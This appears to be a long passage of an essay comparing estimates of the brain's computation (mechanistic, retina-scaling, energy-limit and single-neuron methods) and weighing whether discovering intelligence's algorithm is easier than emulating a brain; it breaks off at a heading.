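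Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses a computer chip to show how far an estimate based on counting parts can exceed the computation a system actually performs. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, 200,000 times less. Similarly, when programmers simulated an old microprocessor, the 6502, transistor by transistor, they lost a factor of about a million in speed.

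Neurons aren't transistors, so neither factor applies to the brain. Counting parts without understanding them can also give too low a figure if the count misses something essential.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computation would be enough to match the brain's performance, assuming that someone could write the right software. The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's signals. The functional method takes the computation that computers need to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit, and the communication method bases its estimate on how much information moves around the brain.

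Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and gave under a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. None of the four methods finds the minimum. Carlsmith compares them to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many a new one needs. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the report, expected the brain to be close to the most efficient design for at least some tasks that use most of its resources. If so, the minimum for the full range of human abilities can't be far below a good estimate of the brain's own computation.

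### Adding up the brain's signals

The mechanistic estimate is a short multiplication:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes × 1 to 100 operations = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Estimates of the spike rate are based mainly on the brain's energy use. Lennie calculated an average of 0.16 spikes a second for cortical neurons, and 0.94 using values that all underestimate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Many older estimates of the brain's computation are based on far higher rates. Bostrom's figure of 10^17 operations per second uses 100 signals a second at each synapse, and with one signal a second it would be about 10^15.

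The lowest estimate is one operation per spike, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The highest estimate, 100, covers a more detailed model by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, which uses 40 operations for how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. The other 60 are a margin for anything else that might matter.

Neurons also combine their inputs and either fire or stay silent. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron many times between spikes, so the two need similar amounts of computation. For 10^11 neurons, a very simple rule applied every 10 milliseconds takes 10^13 FLOP/s. A spiking model by Eugene Izhikevich takes about 10^15, and a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about 10^17. Carlsmith allows up to another 100 operations per spike for learning. Adding the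 estimates for synapses, firing and learning would triple the total, but the inputs are too uncertain for a factor of three to matter much.

Carlsmith expects the brain's other signals to add little because they tend to be slower, less precise or rarer. Releasing one packet of neuropeptides, a class of large signalling molecules, can take about 400 spikes. A glial cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that it does less computing.

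The upper end of the range would be too low if every synapse needed an update each millisecond, since one operation per update already comes to 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s. Some neurons are also extremely precise, such as those that help an owl locate sounds, which respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. But the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can often be summarised with about ten variables, and a program that could calculate those variables directly wouldn't need to model the neurons. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing overall. However, an estimate lowered by summarising neurons in this way already includes some of the saving from redundancy.

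Shiller starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 and reduces it tenfold by leaving out part of the brain. Carlsmith doubted that leaving out part of the brain would make an order-of-magnitude difference, but his target was different from Shiller's. It included neurosurgery and calligraphy, which probably need a cerebellum. Even so, Carlsmith's report is a source for Shiller's starting figure but not for the factor of ten.

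### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method avoids the question of how much biology to model. The best-known version is by Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, has about 100 million neurons. It sends signals to the brain through roughly a million fibres, each reporting on differences in light across a small patch of the image or over time. Robot vision programs do something similar, so Moravec used them to put a price on the retina's work:

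1. Detecting one edge or movement takes a program about 100 instructions.
2. A million detections, one for each fibre, take 100 million instructions.
3. Doing this ten times a second takes 10^9 instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10^14.

This leaves only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's neurons, which Moravec acknowledged is probably too few to simulate a neuron. The estimate is for efficient programs that do the work of groups of a thousand neurons without modelling each neuron.

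The scaling step works only if the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the two tissues are built differently. He preferred to compare neuron counts, which lowers the estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. The retina may also do more computing than average for its size, because good vision matters so much to survival. If so, 10^14 is too high. But 10^14 could be too low, because the retina probably learns less than the cortex does, and its signals run mostly in one direction, while the cortex has a lot of feedback.

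The first step is also uncertain, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash doesn't come, and adapts to a huge range of light levels. Two more recent neural networks predict the spikes that retinal cells send to the brain. One, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, used salamander cells, and Carlsmith estimates that it would need about 10^13 FLOP/s to cover a whole human retina. The other, by Batty and colleagues, used primate cells and would need about 10^14 FLOP/s. The table scales all three figures up to the brain.

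| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Moravec's programs | Salamander network | Primate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 times | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
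| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

The largest gap in the table is between Moravec's programs and the two networks. Predicting every spike takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as finding edges and movement, whereas changing the basis for scaling alters an estimate by a factor of at most 1,000. Reproducing a mechanism can again take far more computation than matching what it achieves. The networks may also be bigger than they need to be, as the models of monkey V4 were before compression. A typical image classifier uses about as much computation as the salamander network but processes much larger images.

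Moravec used chess to check his retina-based estimate of the brain's processing power. Machines reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of the estimated amount, and he thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction independently, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

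Moravec didn't think a small reasoning system could reach full intelligence, though. In an exchange about the estimate (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he called it a giant mistake to try to achieve this by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He thought most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge, which an AI system would need too.

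### Comparing AI systems with brain regions

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, applied the functional method to more complex abilities in 2019. He looked at how much computing Google and Baidu systems used to classify images, transcribe speech and translate text, and compared each system with the brain regions that do similar work. According to Carlsmith, all the comparisons suggested that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s has 10 to 1,000 times the brain's capacity. That puts the brain at 10^12 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

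Calculations of this kind divide an AI system's computing by the share of the brain's work it does. The share is very hard to estimate. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second. Suppose the visual cortex does a tenth of the brain's computing. If the classifier did everything the visual cortex does, the whole brain would need 10^11 FLOP/s. If classifying pictures is 1% of the visual cortex's work, the estimate rises to 10^13, and if it is 0.01%, to 10^15.

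There is good evidence that classifying images is a small part of what the visual cortex does. People use sight to judge distances, plan movements and predict what will happen next. In mice, the animal's own movements affect activity in the primary visual cortex. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in the same area in monkeys, and the picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, but some probably reflects work that an image classifier doesn't do.

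Even a perfect match for one region wouldn't show that the others need the same amount of computation. Ray Kurzweil's similar estimates from other regions provide a partial check. A model of how people locate sounds gave 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10^8, and scaling that up to 10^11 neurons gave 10^15. Moravec's figure is close to both, so the retina may not be a special case. But the regions in all three comparisons handle sensation or movement, and nobody has a comparable figure for the tissue that plans or reasons.

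### Limits from energy and communication

The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, the minimum energy to erase one bit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Sandberg used a smaller value for the minimum and got 1.6 × 10^22 bits a second.

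The brain is probably nowhere near this ceiling. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects the method to produce a substantial overestimate, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its output fibre. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) records a similar opinion from Riedel, a physicist. Biology can be very efficient, and the machinery that builds proteins comes within about a factor of ten of the limit. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy for signalling in the brain. If the whole brain were that wasteful, it would process between 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^16 bits a second.

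A limit on how many bits the brain can erase per second also limits the FLOP/s needed to match it only if reproducing what the brain does takes no more than about one operation per erased bit. A detailed simulation may need more, because a physical process that uses almost no energy can still take enormous computation to model. The limit is more convincing for performance matching, where a program needs to reproduce only the useful results.

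Communication-based estimates start with how often signals cross the connections in a network. The research group AI Impacts put this at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 crossings a second for the brain. The computers it examined had about 600 FLOP/s of processing power for each crossing per second. Applying this ratio to the brain gives roughly 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith hadn't checked the figures in detail and gave this method little attention.

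The range for crossings is about the same as Carlsmith's for spikes at synapses, so this is nearly the mechanistic estimate with 600 operations per spike. The figure of 600 reflects how engineers build computers, which are much better at arithmetic than at moving data. The brain may have a very different balance. If each crossing does only one operation's worth of work, the estimate is 600 times too high.

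### Whether one neuron needs a deep network

The main argument for a much higher figure is that a single neuron might do complicated computation. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites, which can combine inputs in ways other than simple addition, and some dendrites produce spikes of their own. The simplest models leave this out and add up a neuron's inputs as if they all arrived at one point.

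In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues tested how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron. They gave random inputs to a detailed simulation of the cell and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the simulation, a single layer of 128 units was enough.

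Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, two million times the preferred figure of 10^15. This treats every neuron as a cortical pyramidal cell, which is doubtful, since most of the brain's neurons are cerebellar granule cells with very few inputs. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons lowers the total to about 3 × 10^20.

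The size of the network also doesn't show that the neuron does that much useful computation. The researchers themselves suggested that a smaller network might have been enough. The brain also may not depend on every spike arriving at exactly the right millisecond. Carlsmith compares the neuron to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real neuron something their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do this.

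Other simulated neurons have turned out to be simpler. Poirazi and colleagues found that a network with two layers explained 94% of the variation in a detailed model's firing, compared with 82% for one layer. Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted a neuron's voltage with over 90% accuracy by adding its inputs and applying a single curve to the total.

The shape of dendrites also limits how much computation they can add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A simple model needs 1,000 additions and perhaps 10 operations for the firing rule, or 1,010 operations. If ten branches each combine 100 inputs and apply their own 10-operation rule, the total rises to 1,120. Branches can't outnumber inputs, so under these assumptions the total can't grow more than about elevenfold.

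However, this argument counts computation for every input at every time step, while the mechanistic estimate counts it only when a spike arrives. If a computer had to update a hundred branches every millisecond while most synapses were silent, the branches could raise the total a hundredfold. The very high estimates therefore hold only if the fine detail of dendrites affects what a person can do and nothing could produce the same effect with less computation.

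### Estimates low enough for a home computer

Steven Byrnes thinks 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI. He narrowed Carlsmith's range for spikes arriving at synapses to between 10^13 and 10^14 per second, and allowed one operation for each spike. That bound is close to the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s of the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

Byrnes calls the bound conservative because he doubts that a program has to imitate neurons one by one. In one model of the cortex, neurons need only the logical operations AND and OR, which are much simpler than multiplying. If the brain represents an idea with a scattered set of active neurons, a computer could use a serial number instead. Each group of about 100 neurons, called a minicolumn, may also do one job that a programmer could code directly. Neurons are so slow that the brain can't use methods with many steps in a row,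 but a computer can. Byrnes admits that nobody really knows what minicolumns do, so these are only reasons to expect that a program would need less computation.

Others object that graphics cards can't use their full speed on a network like the brain's. Cannell argues that they are fast at multiplying full tables of numbers, whereas most possible connections between neurons don't exist. Filling in the missing connections with zeros would give at least 10^15 connections, and updating them 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s. The chip engineer who disagreed with Byrnes about shared edge detectors assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates a second, which comes to 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second. About 17 H100 chips could do that much low-precision arithmetic. But at one byte per connection, the network would need 68 terabytes of memory, or 850 H100s.

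Both objections assume a program that copies the brain's network, so they don't refute Byrnes if a compact program can do the same work. Without such a program, the bound of 10^14 would be up to 100 times too low if every synapse needed its own calculation and each spike took 100 operations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, went much further, remarking that human-level intelligence might run on a processor from 1982. The Intel 286, released that year, executes one or two million instructions a second. By Moravec's figures, a million instructions a second would be enough to find edges in ten images a second only if each image had about 1,000 points, or roughly 32 by 32. A machine like that couldn't see nearly as well as a person.

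A text-only system wouldn't need to see, but it would still need memory. The 286 can address at most 16 megabytes. That is about an eighth of what Turing allowed for the imitation game, and less than 1/600 of Byrnes's original figure of 10 gigabytes for a person's knowledge. A disk could hold the rest, but at a million bytes a second, the processor would take almost three hours to read all 10 gigabytes once. Yudkowsky's remark could be right only if intelligence needs far less knowledge than people have, or if a program could find the few relevant facts almost immediately.

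### Whether the brain is already close to the limit

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain has little room to become more efficient. It estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 to 10^15 simple operations a second, close to Carlsmith's preferred figure, and criticises Carlsmith for giving weight to too many poorly informed estimates. It then considers the minimum energy any conventional computer could use for the same work.

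Landauer's minimum is the energy needed to erase one bit, but a synapse does something more like multiplying two numbers. Cannell assumes that the more precise synapses are accurate to about eight bits. An analogue device needs about 100,000 charged particles for that precision, at roughly 0.1 electronvolts each. One multiplication then takes at least 1.6 × 10^-15 joules, about 500,000 times Landauer's minimum. At 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second, the brain's synapses need at least 0.16 to 1.6 watts.

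Sending signals along the brain's wiring takes another 0.1 to 1 watt, according to a separate calculation. Cannell uses 10 watts for the brain's total consumption, so the brain's efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the calculated limit. The same reasoning counts against the highest estimates of the brain's computing, because even if all 10 watts went into eight-bit multiplications, the brain could do only about 6 × 10^15 a second.

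Assuming eight bits greatly affects the energy estimate. Each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many particles, so a multiplication at four bits would need around 250 times less energy. Many synapses seem even less precise. Cannell replies that the average depends mostly on the precise ones.

Critics also dispute the figure for wiring. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, one reader calculated that an ordinary 10-gigabit network cable uses a little less energy per bit per metre than Cannell's lowest value. A longer reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, rejects the whole conclusion. Cannell replies there that the claim applies only to conventional computers, which erase information as they work. Reversible computers, which mostly avoid erasing it, could in principle do better, but few people are trying to build them.

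For a small mind, it matters more whether all of the brain's operations are necessary. A machine can do each multiplication with as little energy as physics allows and still do far more multiplications than the task requires. Cannell's evidence on this is that people can recognise what they see in a few dozen steps of neural activity, and that artificial networks trained on pictures develop much the same features as the early visual cortex. If evolution and engineers keep finding the same solution, there may not be a much better one.

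A commenter objected that evolution could produce only methods that suit slow neurons. A programmer who has to calculate the sine of an angle in two ticks of a computer's clock must store a huge table of answers, but with 200 ticks a short formula is enough. The brain has time for perhaps a hundred steps in a second, so it may need enormous numbers of synapses for work that a faster machine could do with a small program. Engineers who copy the brain's highly parallel design would tend to find solutions similar to the brain's, so that resemblance doesn't rule out a much smaller program.

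The two sides are therefore arguing about different kinds of efficiency. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude with current technology and six if they approached Landauer's limit, while better software could provide a gain of about twelve. Cannell's physical argument, if correct, limits only the improvement in chips. Energy use also matters less to an engineer than to an animal. Byrnes calculated that a machine using a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, which is less than most people's wages.

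### What a tenfold saving would change

These estimates differ so much that a factor of ten can be trivial under some and decisive under others. The table converts four of them into numbers of H100 chips at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, assuming the chips run at full speed and have enough memory.

| Estimate for the whole brain | FLOP/s | Chips needed | Chips for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound, and Moravec | 10^14 | 1/20 | 1/200 |
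| Carlsmith's preferred figure | 10^15 | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Top of the mechanistic range | 10^17 | 50 | 5 |
| A deep network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

If matching the whole brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s or less, one chip has enough processing power, so a tenfold saving would affect how many human-level systems could run at once, which is what Shiller wanted to know, rather than whether anyone could build one. The saving would matter most if every neuron had to be modeled with a deep network. The whole brain would then take ten clusters the size of Colossus when it had 100,000 chips, and a tenth of the brain would take one cluster.

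The mechanistic estimate varies by a factor of 100 just from uncertainty about how much computation each spike requires. Leaving out the cerebellum and one hemisphere removes only a little over half of the synapses, so it lowers the estimate about as much as reducing the average firing rate from 0.5 to 0.2 spikes a second. Both rates are within Carlsmith's range.

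## Whether finding the algorithm is easier than copying the brain

The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, described two ways to design an intelligent machine. One is to imitate the brain's physiology to some extent. The other is to analyse activities that take intelligence, such as playing chess or proving theorems, and then get any suitable machine to do them. Good pointed out that someone might imitate intelligence without knowing accurately what it is, by copying the brain's structure without understanding it.

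The way a human-level machine is built affects how small it can be. People who copy the brain faithfully start with everything in it and then have to find parts to remove. A programmer who knows what the brain's algorithm achieves can write a program that does the same job and leave out everything else from the start.

Good expected an ordinary computer to do the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed, and partly random networks to do the rest. He thought this division would roughly match the one between conscious and unconscious thought. People can recognise a face that they couldn't draw, for example, so a programmer has no list of rules to work from. Good listed fifteen facts about brains and people that a designer might have to imitate, including the number of neurons, the apparent randomness of their local wiring, the capacity for pain and even the capacity for mental illness.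 He didn't know how important each one was.

### The child machine and the size of the genome

Turing's 1950 paper suggested simulating a child's mind and then educating it, which would avoid having to analyse adult intelligence. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he thought sixty people might write the program for the imitation game directly in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Working every day, they would write about 1.1 × 10^9 digits, close to the 10^9 bits of storage he allowed for the game.

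Turing preferred to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Experimenters would try one child machine after another. When they found a weakness, they could often guess its cause, so they should make faster progress than natural selection. The teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the pupil.

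The human genome seems small enough to support Turing's hope that the mechanism is simple. It has about three billion chemical letters of four kinds, or roughly 750 megabytes. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this argument in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, adding that most of the DNA is probably junk. Recording only the target of each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take some 450 terabytes, about 600,000 times the size of the genome, because it takes about 36 bits to specify one of 86 billion neurons. The genes must therefore supply rules for growing and adjusting a brain, with most individual connections determined by experience and chance. Good had reached a similar conclusion from the fact that even identical twins have different fingerprints. The cortex is much more complicated than a fingerprint, he reasoned, so its local wiring at birth is probably largely random.

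Critics reply that the genome doesn't limit the complexity of an adult brain, because so much of what the brain contains comes from experience. Even basic parts of the visual system need light to develop properly. This is a good objection if the aim is to reproduce a particular adult, but it is weaker against the child machine, since a newborn has had very little experience and can already learn. The designers of a child machine could also supply experience through books and video.

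However, a limit of 750 megabytes still allows for nearly 20 million lines of ordinary computer code, and even a much shorter program could take decades to find. Genes also rely on the chemistry of cells to do a great deal that a programmer would have to write out.

The genome argument also doesn't support the figure of a tenth, because a short program can need an enormous memory. If intelligence comes from a simple rule applied to a vast number of synapses, the algorithm could be easy to find, but the machine running it could still need to be as large as a brain.

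### Understanding a learner without understanding what it learned

Byrnes accepts that people may never work out how the brain does some things, but he argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that this needn't stop them from building a machine with the same abilities. One of his examples is a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Researchers have found its mechanism extraordinarily complicated, but it only produces a rhythm, which a programmer can generate with a single line of code.

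*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* gives a similar example of how much computation this could save. Byrnes imagines 30 neurons that send a wave of activity repeatedly around a loop. Simulating them with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments each would take about 150 million FLOP/s. Replacing them with the formula for a sine wave, calculated a thousand times a second at perhaps 20 operations each time, would take 20,000 FLOP/s. The formula needs about 7,500 times less computation, but only someone who knows that the neurons are there to keep a rhythm would think to use it.

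Byrnes applies the same reasoning to the neocortex. He regards it as a fairly uniform structure that learns to predict its inputs and uses those predictions to choose actions. If a circuit in it improves those predictions, there should be an explanation of why, and a programmer could write code that does the same. People might still be unable to interpret what the cortex has learned. Similarly, engineers know the rule that adjusts every parameter in an artificial neural network but can't explain what most of the parameters do.

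Byrnes is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks contain many inherited responses. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, in which case its details would have no neat explanation. He therefore claims that the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons. One commenter called this comparison unfair because understanding the worm here means explaining every way its neurons help it survive, while understanding the human means explaining only abilities such as conversation and invention. Byrnes agreed that the human would be far harder to understand by the same standard.

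Byrnes's case depends heavily on how uniform the cortex is. People blind from birth use their visual cortex to read Braille, and the woman known as EG uses her right hemisphere for language, so the same tissue can learn different things. But language usually ends up in the same few areas in everyone, and when it moves, it tends to move to the matching areas on the other side. Those areas may have special wiring that suits them to language. If much of the cortex is specialised, there are many algorithms to find instead of one. Byrnes calls his optimism a gut feeling without much justification, and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. He thinks they mean a much more detailed understanding than an engineer needs.

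### Multiplying on a simulated calculator

Byrnes illustrates how much computation understanding an algorithm could save by comparing two ways to multiply two numbers on a laptop. The laptop's processor can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, tracking thousands of transistors and wires, and have the simulated calculator multiply them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation is orders of magnitude slower. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes guesses that programming the brain's learning algorithms directly would take perhaps a hundredth of the computation needed to simulate the neurons that run them. He says he has no justification for this number.

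In December 2025 he added an example with real measurements. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, generally ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing it perfectly required a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast. Less exact emulators had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. They usually needed corrections for particular games and didn't match every pixel, but the games were recognizably the same. By clock speed alone, a perfect copy took 120 times as much computing as a good one. The real ratio was probably larger, because the newer PC also did more in each clock cycle.

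The console comparison suggests that a hundredfold saving is realistic for some machines. But people designed the calculator and the console, so a simple description of what each does was certain to exist. The programmers of the rough emulators also knew what the games should look like and could fix any that looked wrong. Nobody has a comparable description of the cortex. These examples are therefore evidence of how much we could save by understanding the cortex, but very weak evidence of how hard it would be to understand.

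Dividing Carlsmith's lower estimates by another hundred could also count part of the reduction twice, because those estimates already leave out nearly all of the neuron's biology.

### The case for copying

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is wired and how it responds to signals from knowing why it has that wiring. They think emulation mostly needs the first kind of knowledge. For example, some neuroscientists think groups of neurons firing in rhythm help the brain combine the features of an object into a single idea. If that is right, an accurate model of the neurons will produce the same rhythms and the same effect, even if its makers don't know the theory.

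People trying to emulate a brain would still need some knowledge of it, to decide which measurements matter and to test the emulation against how a working brain behaves. How much they need to know depends on the level of detail. A model built from molecules would need little new theory, because physicists understand the basic mechanics of molecules well, but it would take an impossible amount of computing. A model built from whole brain regions would need little computing, but its makers would have to know what each region does. More computing power can therefore make up for missing knowledge, if enough is available.

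Emulation also has a clearer goal. Its supporters can list the technologies they need and measure progress on each, whereas in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no clear way to tell how far AI was from success. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson lists three requirements: computers, a detailed scan and a good model of each kind of brain cell.

Hanson doubts that finding the algorithm is easy, because he thinks the brain is hard to take apart. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* compares the brain's "code" with software. A programmer who needs a new function usually has plenty of memory, so the easiest option is to write a new module with few links to anything else. Evolution couldn't do that, because brain tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy. New abilities often had to share circuits with old ones instead. Brains also lack the separations that make software easier to read, such as the one between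 memory and processing. Hanson calls the result a "big tangled package" whose pieces do little that is useful by themselves.

A message in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list discussion of Hanson's book about emulations, argues that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than ordinary software, or whether a few principles can explain them without a mass of other details. The parts of the brain might not even share a common "language". Programmers often find old software so hard to improve that they rewrite it, even though, unlike people studying the brain, they can read the source code.

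If the brain is this tangled, Shiller's smaller brain would be hard to extract from it. But Hanson also thinks that when people work through a problem step by step, the whole brain contributes to each step, so ordinary software needs far less computation wherever a simple sequence of steps is enough. By Carlsmith's preferred figure, a person who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers uses 10^16 operations if the whole brain is counted, while a computer needs one.

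His account of the brain's efficiency is harder to apply because two of his claims seem to conflict. He argues that limited space forced evolution to find compact, general circuits, which would leave little to remove. He also suggests that brains withstand damage partly because they have more redundancy than software. Both could be true if the brain has few separate circuits for similar jobs but builds each of them with spare neurons. A designer could then use fewer neurons without finding a simpler algorithm.

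Hanson also uses artificial ears as evidence that emulators can ignore most of the brain's physical detail. He notes that some 200,000 people hear with devices that reproduce only the relation between incoming sound and outgoing signals, without simulating the ear's tissue in detail. The same reasoning could also help programmers, who could ignore the cells altogether if they knew what a circuit was for. But the ear is a favourable case, because engineers know what it does and can measure what enters and leaves it. An area deep in the association cortex may have thousands of inputs that nobody can interpret.

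### Neuroscience tried on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience could explain a system that people already understand. They wanted to challenge the belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data, since even enormous sets of recordings might not help if the methods for analysing them don't work. They used a chip because anyone can check the methods' answers there, which nobody can do with a brain. They chose the 6502, an old microprocessor that programmers have simulated transistor by transistor, and had the simulation run three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

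In one experiment they disabled each of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors in turn, much as neurologists study what people can't do after damage to one part of the brain. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from loading. Some of the rest affected only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that happen to matter more in one game than in another, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of them were specifically for Donkey Kong.

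Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, explains that an electrical engineer would want a description that divides the processor into its working parts. The methods didn't produce one. In *Testing our tools* (2016), a sympathetic commentary, a linguist concludes that the methods couldn't give even an undergraduate's understanding of the circuit.

Others doubted that the result applies to brains. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) questions the assumption, common in the large brain projects, that the brain works like a supercomputer. *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), a blog post about an interview with Jonas, also asks whether the question is relevant. The chip stops working if it loses any one of nearly half its transistors, whereas people lose single neurons all the time without noticing. The chip's games are also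 stored outside it, while the brain keeps what it has learned in the same synapses that do the processing. Methods that fail on a chip could therefore work better on a brain. Still, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor perfectly and repeat any experiment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

The study counts against the view that the brain's algorithm will emerge from enough data. It is less of a problem for Byrnes, who expects progress from researchers who already have ideas about useful algorithms and look for them in the brain. The study also includes a small success for copying. The simulated chip ran the games correctly because its makers had the full wiring and knew how a transistor behaves, and they did not need to know what any part was for.

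The lesion results don't show how to make the chip smaller. About 45% of the transistors (1,565) were dispensable when removed one at a time, but some may serve as backups for each other, and others may matter only in games that nobody tested. Even if all 1,565 could be removed together, more than half of the transistors would remain.

### Copying part of the way

In practice the two routes overlap, because an emulation needs both a scan and rules for how the scanned parts behave. Its makers have to know how each kind of neuron responds within milliseconds and how synapses change over minutes, days and years.

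Rules for how synapses change would be close to what Byrnes is looking for. A team that knew how the cortex learns could build the same rules into an artificial network and train it from the beginning, without copying anyone's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom say that work on emulation could help AI if someone simulated the cortex's small circuits and learning rules efficiently as a general learning system. They also expect that anyone who understood the brain at a high level could probably use that understanding to make AI, which would remove some of the reasons for emulating a brain. Some people who fear advanced AI oppose emulation research because they expect it to produce useful pieces of a brain long before it produces a whole person.

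Researchers may well find the brain's learning rules before they can copy a whole brain, because they can study how synapses learn in mice or in cells grown in a dish, whereas scanning a human brain within a decade would take tens of thousands of microscopes. But they might not understand the rules they find. A model of a synapse might fit every measurement using dozens of numbers that nobody can explain, which would be good enough for an emulation but of little help in designing a smaller system. A learning rule might also be useless without the brain's overall layout, or without the instincts that make babies pay attention to faces and speech. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, and it hasn't led to a general learning method.

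Emulators who can't find a rule may train an artificial network to fill the gap, as Cowley and colleagues did for single neurons in monkeys. Each gap filled this way makes the result less a copy of the brain and more an ordinary AI system. The result would also resemble the mixture Good predicted, but with copied brain tissue in place of his partly random networks.

Byrnes thinks that even if people copied the brain first, they would soon find the algorithm. If the first human-level AI is needlessly complicated, like an atom-by-atom simulation of a calculator, he expects somebody to find the part responsible for its intelligence and program it more efficiently within about three years of the AI becoming widely known. The main reason to doubt this is Hanson's tangled package, which might contain no such part.

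### Why a tenth needs some understanding

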